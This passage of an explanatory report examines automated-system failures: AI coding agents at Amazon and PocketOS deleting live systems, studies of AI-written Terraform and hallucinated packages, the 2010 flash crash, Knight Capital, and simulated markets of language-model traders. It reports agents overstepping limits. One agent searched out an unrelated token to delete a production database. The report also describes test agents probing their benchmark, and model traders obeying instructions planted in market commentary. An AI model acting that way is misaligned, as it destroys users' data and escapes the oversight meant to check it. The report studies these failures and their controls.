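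Such checks can miss a silent failure. If Cloudflare's staged release had measured only error pages, the old proxy's bot scores of zero would have passed at every stage. Each of Cloudflare's teams chooses its own measurements, so the Bot Management team could track the share of requests that score zero. Keeping the previous file after a failure creates a similar problem, because websites stay up while the model's information about bots gets older. Entropic Thoughts asked in November how long Bot Management could run on an outdated file before anyone noticed.

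## AI coding agents and live infrastructure: the Amazon and PocketOS incidents

An AI agent reportedly took the damaging step itself at Amazon in December 2025 and at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026, whereas human engineers made the change that set off Cloudflare's outage. A human user had given each agent a task, but the damaging commands went straight to other software, which carried them out, apparently without anyone reading them first.

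### Infrastructure code and permissions

Many companies rent their servers from a cloud provider and describe what they need in *infrastructure code*, text that creates, changes or destroys servers, databases and networks when someone runs it. With Terraform, the most widely used tool, an engineer describes the desired result, such as two servers and one database. Terraform compares this with what already exists, lists what it would create, change or destroy, and makes the changes once a person or script approves the list.

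A few changed lines could copy the umbrella retailer's whole system to another country or, if they were wrong, delete it just as fast. Some settings cannot be changed on an existing database, so even an edit that turns on encryption can lead Terraform to delete the database and create an empty one. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran Terraform's "destroy" command and removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data.

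A cloud provider checks the sender's *permissions* before carrying out a command. An engineer usually gets these through a *role*, a named set of allowed actions. A program often gets them through a *key* or *token*, a string of characters that works like a password. The provider generally cannot tell whether a person or an agent wrote the command. An agent that works under an engineer's role or finds a token can therefore do anything that role or token allows, even if its task requires much less.

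Broad permissions were common before agents. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey that found overly generous administrator permissions in 84.5% of Terraform projects. Companies have mostly avoided harm from this because an engineer who can delete the live database knows which one is live and doesn't want to delete it. An agent with the same permissions may not know which database is live.

### Kiro and the Cost Explorer interruption

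Amazon's agent was Kiro, a coding tool that the company both sells and uses itself. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro change a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also found that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives only an approximate date for the interruption, mid-December.

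Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

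These accounts mostly describe different parts of the same sequence of events. An engineer had a role with broader permissions than expected, Kiro worked under that role and deleted the environment, and Cost Explorer stopped working. Amazon emphasizes the role and the outage's limited impact, while the newspaper's sources emphasize what Kiro did with the role. In its published statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

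The incident seems to have required both a role with broad permissions and the agent's choice to delete the system. Amazon is right that a script or a tired engineer with the same role could have deleted it too. Deleting and recreating a system is a normal way to repair a test environment that nobody depends on, but an engineer who knew that customers were using this system would probably have looked for another way. Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorization by default. If so, someone had either changed that setting or approved the deletion, and either would support the company's claim of user error.

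The accounts conflict over a second incident. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports that Amazon made a narrower denial, saying the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both sides could be right if the incident affected an internal system or another part of Amazon.

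Amazon also called the involvement of AI a coincidence. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company's leaders wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week. With that much use, AI tools will be involved in many outages they did not cause, so a count of "AI-related" incidents can overstate how many AI caused. But coincidence does little to explain an outage in which the agent itself reportedly did the deleting.

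The fault took about 13 hours to stop, if the newspaper's figure is right. Amazon said only that it was "brief". Neither the newspaper nor Amazon has said how long it took to detect. The fault affected one service in one region, and customers lost little beyond the ability to view their bills. This evidence fits fairly well with the proximity view, which expects firms to contain such faults themselves.

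### The March 2026 review

Three weeks later, Amazon disputed another report. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a March 10 meeting at which retail engineers would examine recent outages. Amazon's briefing note mentioned a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault had widespread effects, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes the worst outage as six hours in which millions of customers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices.

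Amazon answered that none of the incidents reviewed had involved AI-written code and that only one had involved AI tools. In the incident that did, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also disputed the headline of Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), denying that it had introduced new approval rules for AI-assisted work.

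Amazon's answer covers outages from a single week, while the briefing note covered several months, so the answer does not refute the note. But given that answer, the six-hour outage is not an established failure of AI-written code. In the one case Amazon confirmed, a trained engineer read the AI's output and then acted on it. The error was plausible, like the repealed statute given to the tenant, and human review did not stop it.

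### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and rents servers from the hosting company Railway. On the afternoon of Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's *staging environment*, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

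PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. The agent ran into mismatched login details and tried to fix them by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk. It had no token for this, so it searched for one, found it in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single delete command to Railway's *API*, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. Nine seconds later, the live database was gone. The backups that PocketOS could see were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

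Retellings disagree about whose key the agent used and who makes Cursor. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key. Statements from PocketOS and Railway contradict this. Crane wrote that he had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway. Railway's official account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms that it was a Railway token stored on the user's machine. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly attributes Cursor to Anthropic, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* for ABC News, wrongly attributes it to Railway. These errors matter because they shift responsibility among the companies. PocketOS stored the token, Railway accepted it, Cursor supplied the agent and Anthropic supplied the model.

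Crane and Railway disagree about the token's power. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, but conceded that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the job required.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced the text he called a confession, in which it admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The agent also quoted a rule it had supposedly broken, against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a disk at a hosting company.

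Railway already protected website users well against this mistake. In an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab explained that only an administrator could delete a volume on the website, after a two-factor check if the account had one. Railway then emailed the administrators and waited 48 hours so they could cancel. The deletion in this incident came through the API, which deleted volumes immediately because automated scripts had always relied on it to do so. Railway had therefore protected the website but not the machine-to-machine route, which is roughly the allocation of safeguards that the proximity view recommends.

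Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, so all later reservations and new accounts were missing. When people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from PocketOS's database but remained in the payment system, which kept billing them.

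Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It recovered the data on Sunday. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch, so the technical work took up very little of the roughly two days the data was missing. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, and Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the website. Some of what Crane thought was destroyed may therefore have survived all along.

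The incident also affected rental companies and travelers who had not chosen Cursor and had no say over the token. The companies lost their records for a weekend, and travelers stood waiting at their counters. PocketOS could notice the fault within minutes, which is consistent with the proximity view, but it could not end it.

### How often does AI-written infrastructure code go wrong?

Two incidents are too few to show how often agents fail. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) measured errors by having seven models write Terraform for 17 tasks on AWS. Among the three large commercial models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), 79% to 85% of the files passed Terraform's validity check. When the prompt did not mention security, none of the valid files compared passed Checkov, a scanner that looks for problems with encryption, access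 control and logging. When the prompt listed the exact rules to follow, 23% of Claude Opus 4's files passed, compared with under 2% of the other two models' files.

Checkov is a harsh test because it rejects a file for breaking a single rule. Trivy, which checks only for more serious problems, passed 92.5% of Claude Opus 4's files under the same detailed prompt, but only about one in six of GPT-5.4's. There was no human comparison group, and newer models have replaced all three. The more lasting finding is that whether a file was valid had little to do with whether it was secure. WizardCoder, a smaller open model, wrote valid files 78% of the time, but none of those compared passed Checkov. An invalid file does little damage because Terraform refuses to run it, but a valid file that leaves customer data open to the internet runs without an error, much as Cloudflare's old proxy did when it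 scored every visitor zero.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) found that agents introduced signs of waste or poor upkeep, such as oversized servers, about as often as people did. The study collected 349,156 *pull requests*, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject, from public projects between January 2025 and May 2026. It matched 2,645 pairs of Terraform changes, one by an agent and one by a person, from the same project at about the same time. The agents introduced these problems in 10.4% of cases and the people in 10.3%.

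This is good evidence that agents' everyday infrastructure code is no sloppier than people's, at least in those respects. The matched comparison did not cover security, and the hand-checked sample had too few destructive changes to support firm conclusions about them. Agents' changes were about four times as large as people's, which makes them harder to review. Maintainers were more cautious with openly labeled agent changes, merging them 8.4 percentage points less often than human changes of the same type in the same project. Neither Kiro's deletion nor the one at PocketOS seems to have gone through this kind of review.

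Agents that operate live systems rarely do something drastic on any single step. *InfraBench* (2026), a set of 12 test tasks for such agents, flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands, or about one in 600. Some were destructive shortcuts, and others were attempts to probe how the test worked. This low rate is only partly reassuring, because an agent can issue hundreds of commands in a day.

Wang and colleagues tested what makes ordinary tasks end in disaster by reconstructing 96 publicly reported agent failures offline. Each reconstruction had a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. One was based on a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit, a software company, deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. In the reconstruction, the project's automated tests used the live database, so running them wiped it, while in the control they used a temporary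 database. Current models destroyed the live data in about half of the reconstruction's runs and in none of the control's 15 runs.

Across all the rebuilds, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the cause was absent. Wang and colleagues chose the situations because an agent had already failed in them, so these rates do not apply to everyday work. They do show that newer models still make these mistakes. Of the 72 reported incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. The agents were doing what their task required but missed an ordinary detail, such as the fact that a database was shared with the live site.

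*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 engineering leaders had seen a live incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. This is the most alarming figure in circulation, but also the weakest. Undo ran the survey in July and August 2026, and it sells debugging tools, which become more attractive the more bugs AI writes. The managers surveyed also judged for themselves what counted as linked. At companies where most engineers use AI tools, a high number would be unsurprising even if the tools caused no extra outages.

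### Packages that do not exist

Some errors come from *packages*, ready-made pieces of software that programmers install by name from public registries. Language models sometimes invent package names. An attacker who finds out which names they tend to invent can publish malware under one of them, which is known as *slopsquatting*. Anyone with an email address can register a package on the two largest registries.

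In 2025 Spracklen and colleagues found that commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the package names in their code, and open models 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and found rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. The one open model no longer did much worse than the commercial ones, but the best new model did no better than the best old one. All five models had 104 invented names in common. This is a possible common-mode failure, because a single malicious package using one of those names could reach customers of four AI companies.

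Attackers have made little use of this so far. Within about six months someone had registered roughly 1% of the invented names, and Churilov found malware in one of those cases. The models also suggested at least 23 other names of packages that the registries had already removed for carrying malware. The study did not test agents that can look up a package before installing it, and these may do better. But when an agent installs packages itself, the developer loses a chance to notice an odd name.

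### What each control would have changed

Narrower permissions would have stopped both deletions at the first command. At Amazon, the engineer's role could have allowed Kiro to change Cost Explorer's settings without allowing it to delete the environment. For PocketOS, Railway described narrower tokens for automated scripts, but these limit *where* a token works, such as one project, and Crane's token presumably had to work on the live system, where the customers' domains were. He needed a token limited by *action*, one that could only edit domains. The safest course, as Wang and colleagues advise, is to give agents no access to credentials for live systems.

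Requiring a second approval would probably have prevented both deletions too, if the approver had understood the request. Amazon chose this remedy. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, requiring the user's confirmation eliminated the harm for all five models.

However, users get tired of confirming actions. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off their agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials for live databases, and two of the agents later deleted tables from live systems. Both were scratch tables that the developers had meant to discard, so nothing was lost, and the company did not treat the deletions as security incidents. Asking for approval only before irreversible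 actions would interrupt developers less often and give them less reason to switch the prompts off.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for either control. Wang and colleagues found that repeating a rule to the agent did not prevent most of the harm. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would wipe the live database, worked much better and cut harm to 2% for one Claude model. But someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and at PocketOS nobody knew that a token for web domains could delete a disk.

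Delayed deletion has the advantage of not depending on anyone foreseeing the problem. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API as well. Had it done so before the incident, Crane could have undone the command on Friday afternoon. Such a delay is an automatic stop, though Anthropic's usage policy does not require one here. A delay would have helped Amazon less, because a service goes down as soon as its servers stop, even if the provider keeps their contents. Staged release, Cloudflare's remedy, would have done little for PocketOS, which had only one live database.

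Separate backups are the last resort, and at PocketOS they only partly worked. Railway's off-site copies could protect the data from permanent loss, but PocketOS did not know they existed and could not restore them. If PocketOS had kept a recent copy with another provider, it could have loaded that copy itself on Friday evening, and the rental firms would have had most of their bookings before their first customers arrived on Saturday.

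## The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital's 2012 loss

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 and Knight Capital's loss on August 1, 2012 both came from conventional trading programs, which followed rules that programmers had written. Neither involved AI in today's sense, but they are among the best-documented failures of machine-to-machine pipelines, because exchanges record every trade and US regulators could reconstruct both events minute by minute. Stock markets have also used automatic stops since the late 1980s, so there is some evidence of what they can do.

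### A sale paced by trading volume

On the afternoon of May 6, share prices were already falling on bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies.

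Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash that October. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account of the sale. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell about 900 in the next. This approach is often sensible because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

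The program's own sales added to the volume. Dealers who bought the 900 contracts soon resold them, each resale counted as new trading, and the program sold more in response. As an illustration, suppose that each contract it sold led to five trades within a minute, counting the first sale. The program would then sell nearly twice as fast as it would if its own contracts didn't add to the volume. Above about 11 trades per contract, its sales would keep accelerating, because 9% of 11 is roughly one. The joint report found that the company sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. Once in the previous 12 months, it had taken more than five hours to sell as many, using methods that also took account of price and time.

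The first buyers included *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. At about 2:41 they began selling what they had bought. Few other buyers were left, so they mostly traded with one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. Volume was high, but real demand was disappearing, and by 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

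Kirilenko and colleagues compared these trades with those of the previous three days and found that the high-frequency traders' behavior did not change significantly as prices fell. Together, the high-frequency traders and the slower dealers never held more than 6,000 contracts. During the fall, long-term sellers sold almost 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, so the two groups could not have absorbed the difference without exceeding their usual limits. The slower dealers did change how they traded, and some withdrew.

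### From futures to shares

Some firms profit from small price differences between markets. When E-minis became cheaper than the matching shares, these firms bought E-minis and sold the shares, or funds that hold all 500 stocks. Such trading normally keeps prices in the two markets in line, but on May 6 it spread the selling from futures to shares within minutes. According to the SEC (2011), the Dow Jones index was already down almost 4% when, starting at 2:42 p.m., it lost nearly 600 more points in about five minutes, leaving it almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close. Some accounts, including one in Fortune (2016), wrongly place the whole drop in those few minutes.

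The fall in futures ended with an automatic five-second trading halt at 2:45:28. Software at CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, triggered the halt because waiting orders were about to move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until the exchange reopened with an auction. Prices then stabilized, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to where it had been before the fall.

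Trading stopped about three and a half minutes after the steep fall began, without anyone having to notice a problem first. The pause was meant to let new buy orders arrive before more sales went through, and the timing closely fits that purpose. Still, prices might have turned without the pause, and a single event cannot rule that out.

The stock exchanges had no such pause for individual shares. They would have stopped all trading only after a 10% fall in the Dow, which did not happen. Schapiro (2010), the SEC's chairman at the time, explained in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* that many firms had programmed their software to stop offering to buy or sell shares if a broad index moved abnormally. Brokers also sent more orders to the public exchanges. They normally matched or filled about 30% of share trading away from the exchanges, but only 10% at the height of the crash.

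Individual investors' orders therefore reached exchanges that had almost no buyers for some shares, even after futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny or less.

### The dispute over the cause

The joint report's account centered on the mutual fund company's sale. CME Group (2010) replied that its markets had "functioned properly" and that the sale was genuine hedging. CME has an interest in defending its customers and its software, but the regulators had also described the sale as a hedge. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded from the report that there was "no one culprit".

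Researchers have since disagreed about how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it a less convincing cause of the collapse. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were instructions to sell immediately at the best available price. Kirilenko and colleagues favor the second account. Their study broadly agrees with the regulators, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the regulators based part of their report on its first draft.

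In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) alleged that Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home near London's Heathrow Airport, had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. It said he did this by *spoofing*, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. Fortune (2015) noted that US regulators had never before linked the crash to market manipulation.

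Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted using an automated program, among other techniques, to make at least $12.8 million. He also admitted allegations in the CFTC's complaint as part of a settlement (CFTC, 2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government identify other market cheats.

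Sarao's conviction does not establish that he caused the crash. The Justice Department's summary of his plea does not mention the crash, and he spoofed the market for about five years with only one such crash in that time. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), which used much finer timing data than earlier studies, concluded that his orders were "highly unlikely" to have been the cause. They instead blamed a combination of market conditions that day and a large sale carried out in a "particularly dislocating manner", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. This is close to the joint report's view and seems the better explanation, although Sarao's orders may have made market conditions slightly worse.

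The science magazine Nautilus compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant because both are complex and tightly coupled, which is how Perrow described systems in which serious accidents are normal. If the comparison is right, identifying the trigger matters less than it seems to, because a different large order on another bad day could have had a similar effect.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

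Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the firm's loss to one server.

Knight's *order router* split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To sell 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders of 100 and stop when a counter reached 1,000. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders after it had sold all the customer's shares.

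In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for small investors' orders. Its engineers reused a *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. In the new code, "yes" meant the order could go to the new program. They installed this code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work. The staged installation did not expose the mistake, presumably because no orders used the flag until the program opened on August 1.

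Between 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Seven servers then handled customers' orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the exchanges, because the part of Knight's software that recorded customers' orders as complete did not pass this information to the router. From 212 customer orders, the router produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It eventually lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

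Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up when the market opened, but the firm took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. The account they were looking at mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading.

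Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Going back to an earlier version is a standard remedy, and Cloudflare now does it automatically. But incoming orders still carried the reused flag, which triggered Power Peg in the old code, so the seven servers now had the same fault as the eighth.

### Limits on prices and limits on firms

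Knight's loss came from a defect in its own software and the lack of a control that could have contained it. The flash crash had no equivalent defect. The mutual fund company's program sold at its set pace, high-frequency traders kept their holdings small as usual, and other firms traded on price differences between futures and shares. Even the programs that withdrew from the market were designed to do so. Each program could probably have passed a test on its own.

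The two failures therefore needed automatic stops in different places. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing blocked further orders once the account exceeded it. At the average rate Knight's positions grew, the account would have passed the limit in about one second. A limit of this kind would not have prevented the flash crash, because the mutual fund company intended to sell $4.1 billion of contracts and could afford to.

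A pause in trading suits a flash crash better than a failure like Knight's. After the 2010 crash, the SEC and the exchanges quickly introduced a five-minute pause for many individual shares whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. This rule was already in force when Knight's router failed, but Knight was losing large sums on many shares whose prices looked fairly normal. The SEC's order identifies only 37 of the 154 stocks as moving by more than 10% while Knight dominated trading in them, and those moves could take up to 45 minutes.

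Schapiro pointed out that one odd trade could trigger the original pause. Starting in 2013, exchanges replaced it with *price bands*, which block trades too far above or below a share's average price over the last five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

For brokers, the main change was the SEC's *market access rule*, which it had proposed before the flash crash and adopted in November 2010. The rule requires *pre-trade limits*, checks that an order must pass before it reaches an exchange. A broker's controls must block orders that would exceed a preset amount of credit or capital, seem to be duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

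Most of the rule had applied to Knight for a year when its router failed. After an assessment that consisted largely of listing existing controls, Knight's compliance staff had decided that the firm complied. In October 2011, another Knight system used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million, but Knight fixed only the faults behind that incident. In March 2012, its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply but did not state that its controls complied. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Knight's failure is strong evidence that a legal duty to have limits can fail, but little evidence against the limits themselves, because the firm lacked the ones that mattered.

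In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion instead. British regulators found that Citigroup's pre-trade limits blocked $255 billion of this. The limits kept the error from becoming much worse, but the remaining $189 billion met only warnings that the trader could override. The trader received hundreds of warnings and could dismiss them without reading them all. The $189 billion then went to a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader canceled the order.

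The record of pauses and price bands is less clear. On August 24, 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower, the bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses. No large company's shares sold for a penny, as some had in 2010, but many exchange-traded funds fell much further than the shares they held. Critics argued that the pauses contributed to this, because it is hard to price a fund while some of the shares it holds are not trading.

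Pauses also do little to stop a fall that reflects real bad news. Trading paused across the entire US stock market on four days in March 2020, as covid spread, and on three of those days the market closed lower than it was when the pause began. The five-second pause in 2010 probably worked so well because willing buyers existed and only needed a moment to return.

### Which individuals lost money

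Knight's owners bore most of its loss. Its shares fell by about three quarters in two days, and a group of investors then rescued it with $400 million in exchange for most of the company. Knight's orders also gave some other traders worse prices during the 45 minutes and gave others better ones. This fits the proximity view fairly well, since most of the damage stayed with the firm that ran the software and the people who had chosen to invest in it.

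The flash crash fits less well. Many of the individuals who lost money on May 6 had *stop-loss orders*, standing instructions to sell a share if its price falls below a chosen level. An investor with a $50 share might have set the level at $45. Once the price reached $45, the order usually became an instruction to sell at whatever price was available, which might be $30. The share could be back near $50 by the end of the afternoon, but the investor no longer owned it. Stop-loss orders are meant to protect investors, but here they also added to the selling.

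Schapiro estimated that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of individuals' stop-loss orders between 2:30 and 3:00 that afternoon. She calculated that these investors would have lost more than $200 million if each sale had been 10% below the day's closing price. She offered the $200 million figure only as a hypothetical example, though people often repeat it as a measured loss.

The exchanges canceled trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 level. This protected people who had sold for a penny, but not those who had sold at half price. A year after the crash, the host of the US radio program Marketplace (2011) told Schapiro in an interview that some listeners whose shares had been sold automatically now faced huge tax bills.

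## Simulated markets of language-model traders

The trading programs of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules and could not weigh a news story. A language model can read a headline, compare a share's price with an estimate of what the company is worth, and place an order. If such traders are competent, more of them should keep prices closer to what companies are worth, but traders that are competent in the same way may all be wrong at once. Nobody can test this on a real stock exchange, so researchers have built artificial markets and filled them with language models.

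### Traders who can see what a share is worth

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in a single share over 100 rounds. They set the share's true value at $100, raised it to $120 at round 33 and cut it to $90 at round 66. Language models traded alongside *noise traders*, simple programs that buy and sell at random. In each round, a model received recent prices, its own cash and share holdings, and an imperfect signal of the true value, then chose to buy, sell or hold. The price rose or fell in proportion to net buying per trader.

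Each run used copies of one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. With all three, the gap between price and true value shrank steadily as the model's copies replaced noise traders. In markets with no noise traders, the gap averaged about $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. Sonnet is generally the most capable of the three but had the largest gap, because it traded the fewest shares for each dollar of mispricing.

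This comparison favors the models because they received a signal of the true value in every round, while noise traders have no information about it. In a real market, working out that value is the hard part. The result does show that many similar agents acting on good information need not destabilize a market.

### The same traders with bad information

Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's prompt in each round. When the comments were ordinary and pointed in different directions, the models still kept prices closer to true value than noise traders did. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the value signal was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. An agent that believed the comments and saw a value of $120 would think the share was worth $92 to $96, so at a price of $100 it would sell when it should buy.

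Under the misleading commentary, the average gap between price and true value widened as the models' share of the market grew. With no noise traders left, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. Every order the models placed under ordinary commentary had pushed the price toward true value. Under the misleading commentary, 68% of Gemini's orders did, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

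The more capable the model, the worse it did. But the test covered only three models, and the commentary contained an instruction. A model that follows instructions well will do badly on this test, so the result partly measures instruction-following. Following such instructions is still a weakness in an agent that reads the news, because anyone can write one into a news story.

### Why correlation matters more than skill

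One misled trader among thousands does little damage, because the others trade against it. The damage depends on how far the traders' errors line up. Suppose each of N traders places an order that misses the right size by some number of shares. The errors average zero, each has variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their total orders is then

Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

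If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. Take 100 traders whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 shares, so that σ² is 100. The variance of the total is 10,000, and its square root, the typical error, is 100 shares. That is only one share per trader, because most of the errors cancel. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 495,000 and the typical error rises to about 711 shares. Adding more traders helps in the first case but hardly at all in the second:

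| Number of traders | Typical error per trader, independent | Typical error per trader, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 share | 7.1 shares |
| 10,000 | 0.1 share | 7.1 shares |

Doubling the accuracy of each of the 100 correlated traders cuts the typical error in the total from 711 shares to 355. Lowering their correlation to 0.05 without improving their accuracy cuts it more, from 711 to 244.

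To find out how correlated real models are, Ross and colleagues gave seven of them the same 64 trading situations. They removed the part of each order explained by the gap between price and value, then compared the residuals across all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models had more similar residuals. Averaging over an unlimited number of such models would have cut the variance of the residuals by only about half, which implies a correlation near the 0.5 in the example. Residuals from two models made by the same company were not significantly more alike than those from models made by different companies. If that holds generally, firms cannot protect the market just by buying models from different companies.

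The evidence for a link with capability is suggestive at best. The 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they are not independent. The leftovers may not be errors, since a model might have reacted sensibly to an analyst's view. The market simulation did not test whether the rise in correlation makes prices worse.

### Bank runs among cautious agents

Groups of agents can fail collectively without misleading news. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) built FRAIL, a set of three simulated financial settings in which each agent's choice changes the situation the others face. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and four Chinese developers, running each model five times in each setting. All the agents in a run were copies of one model.

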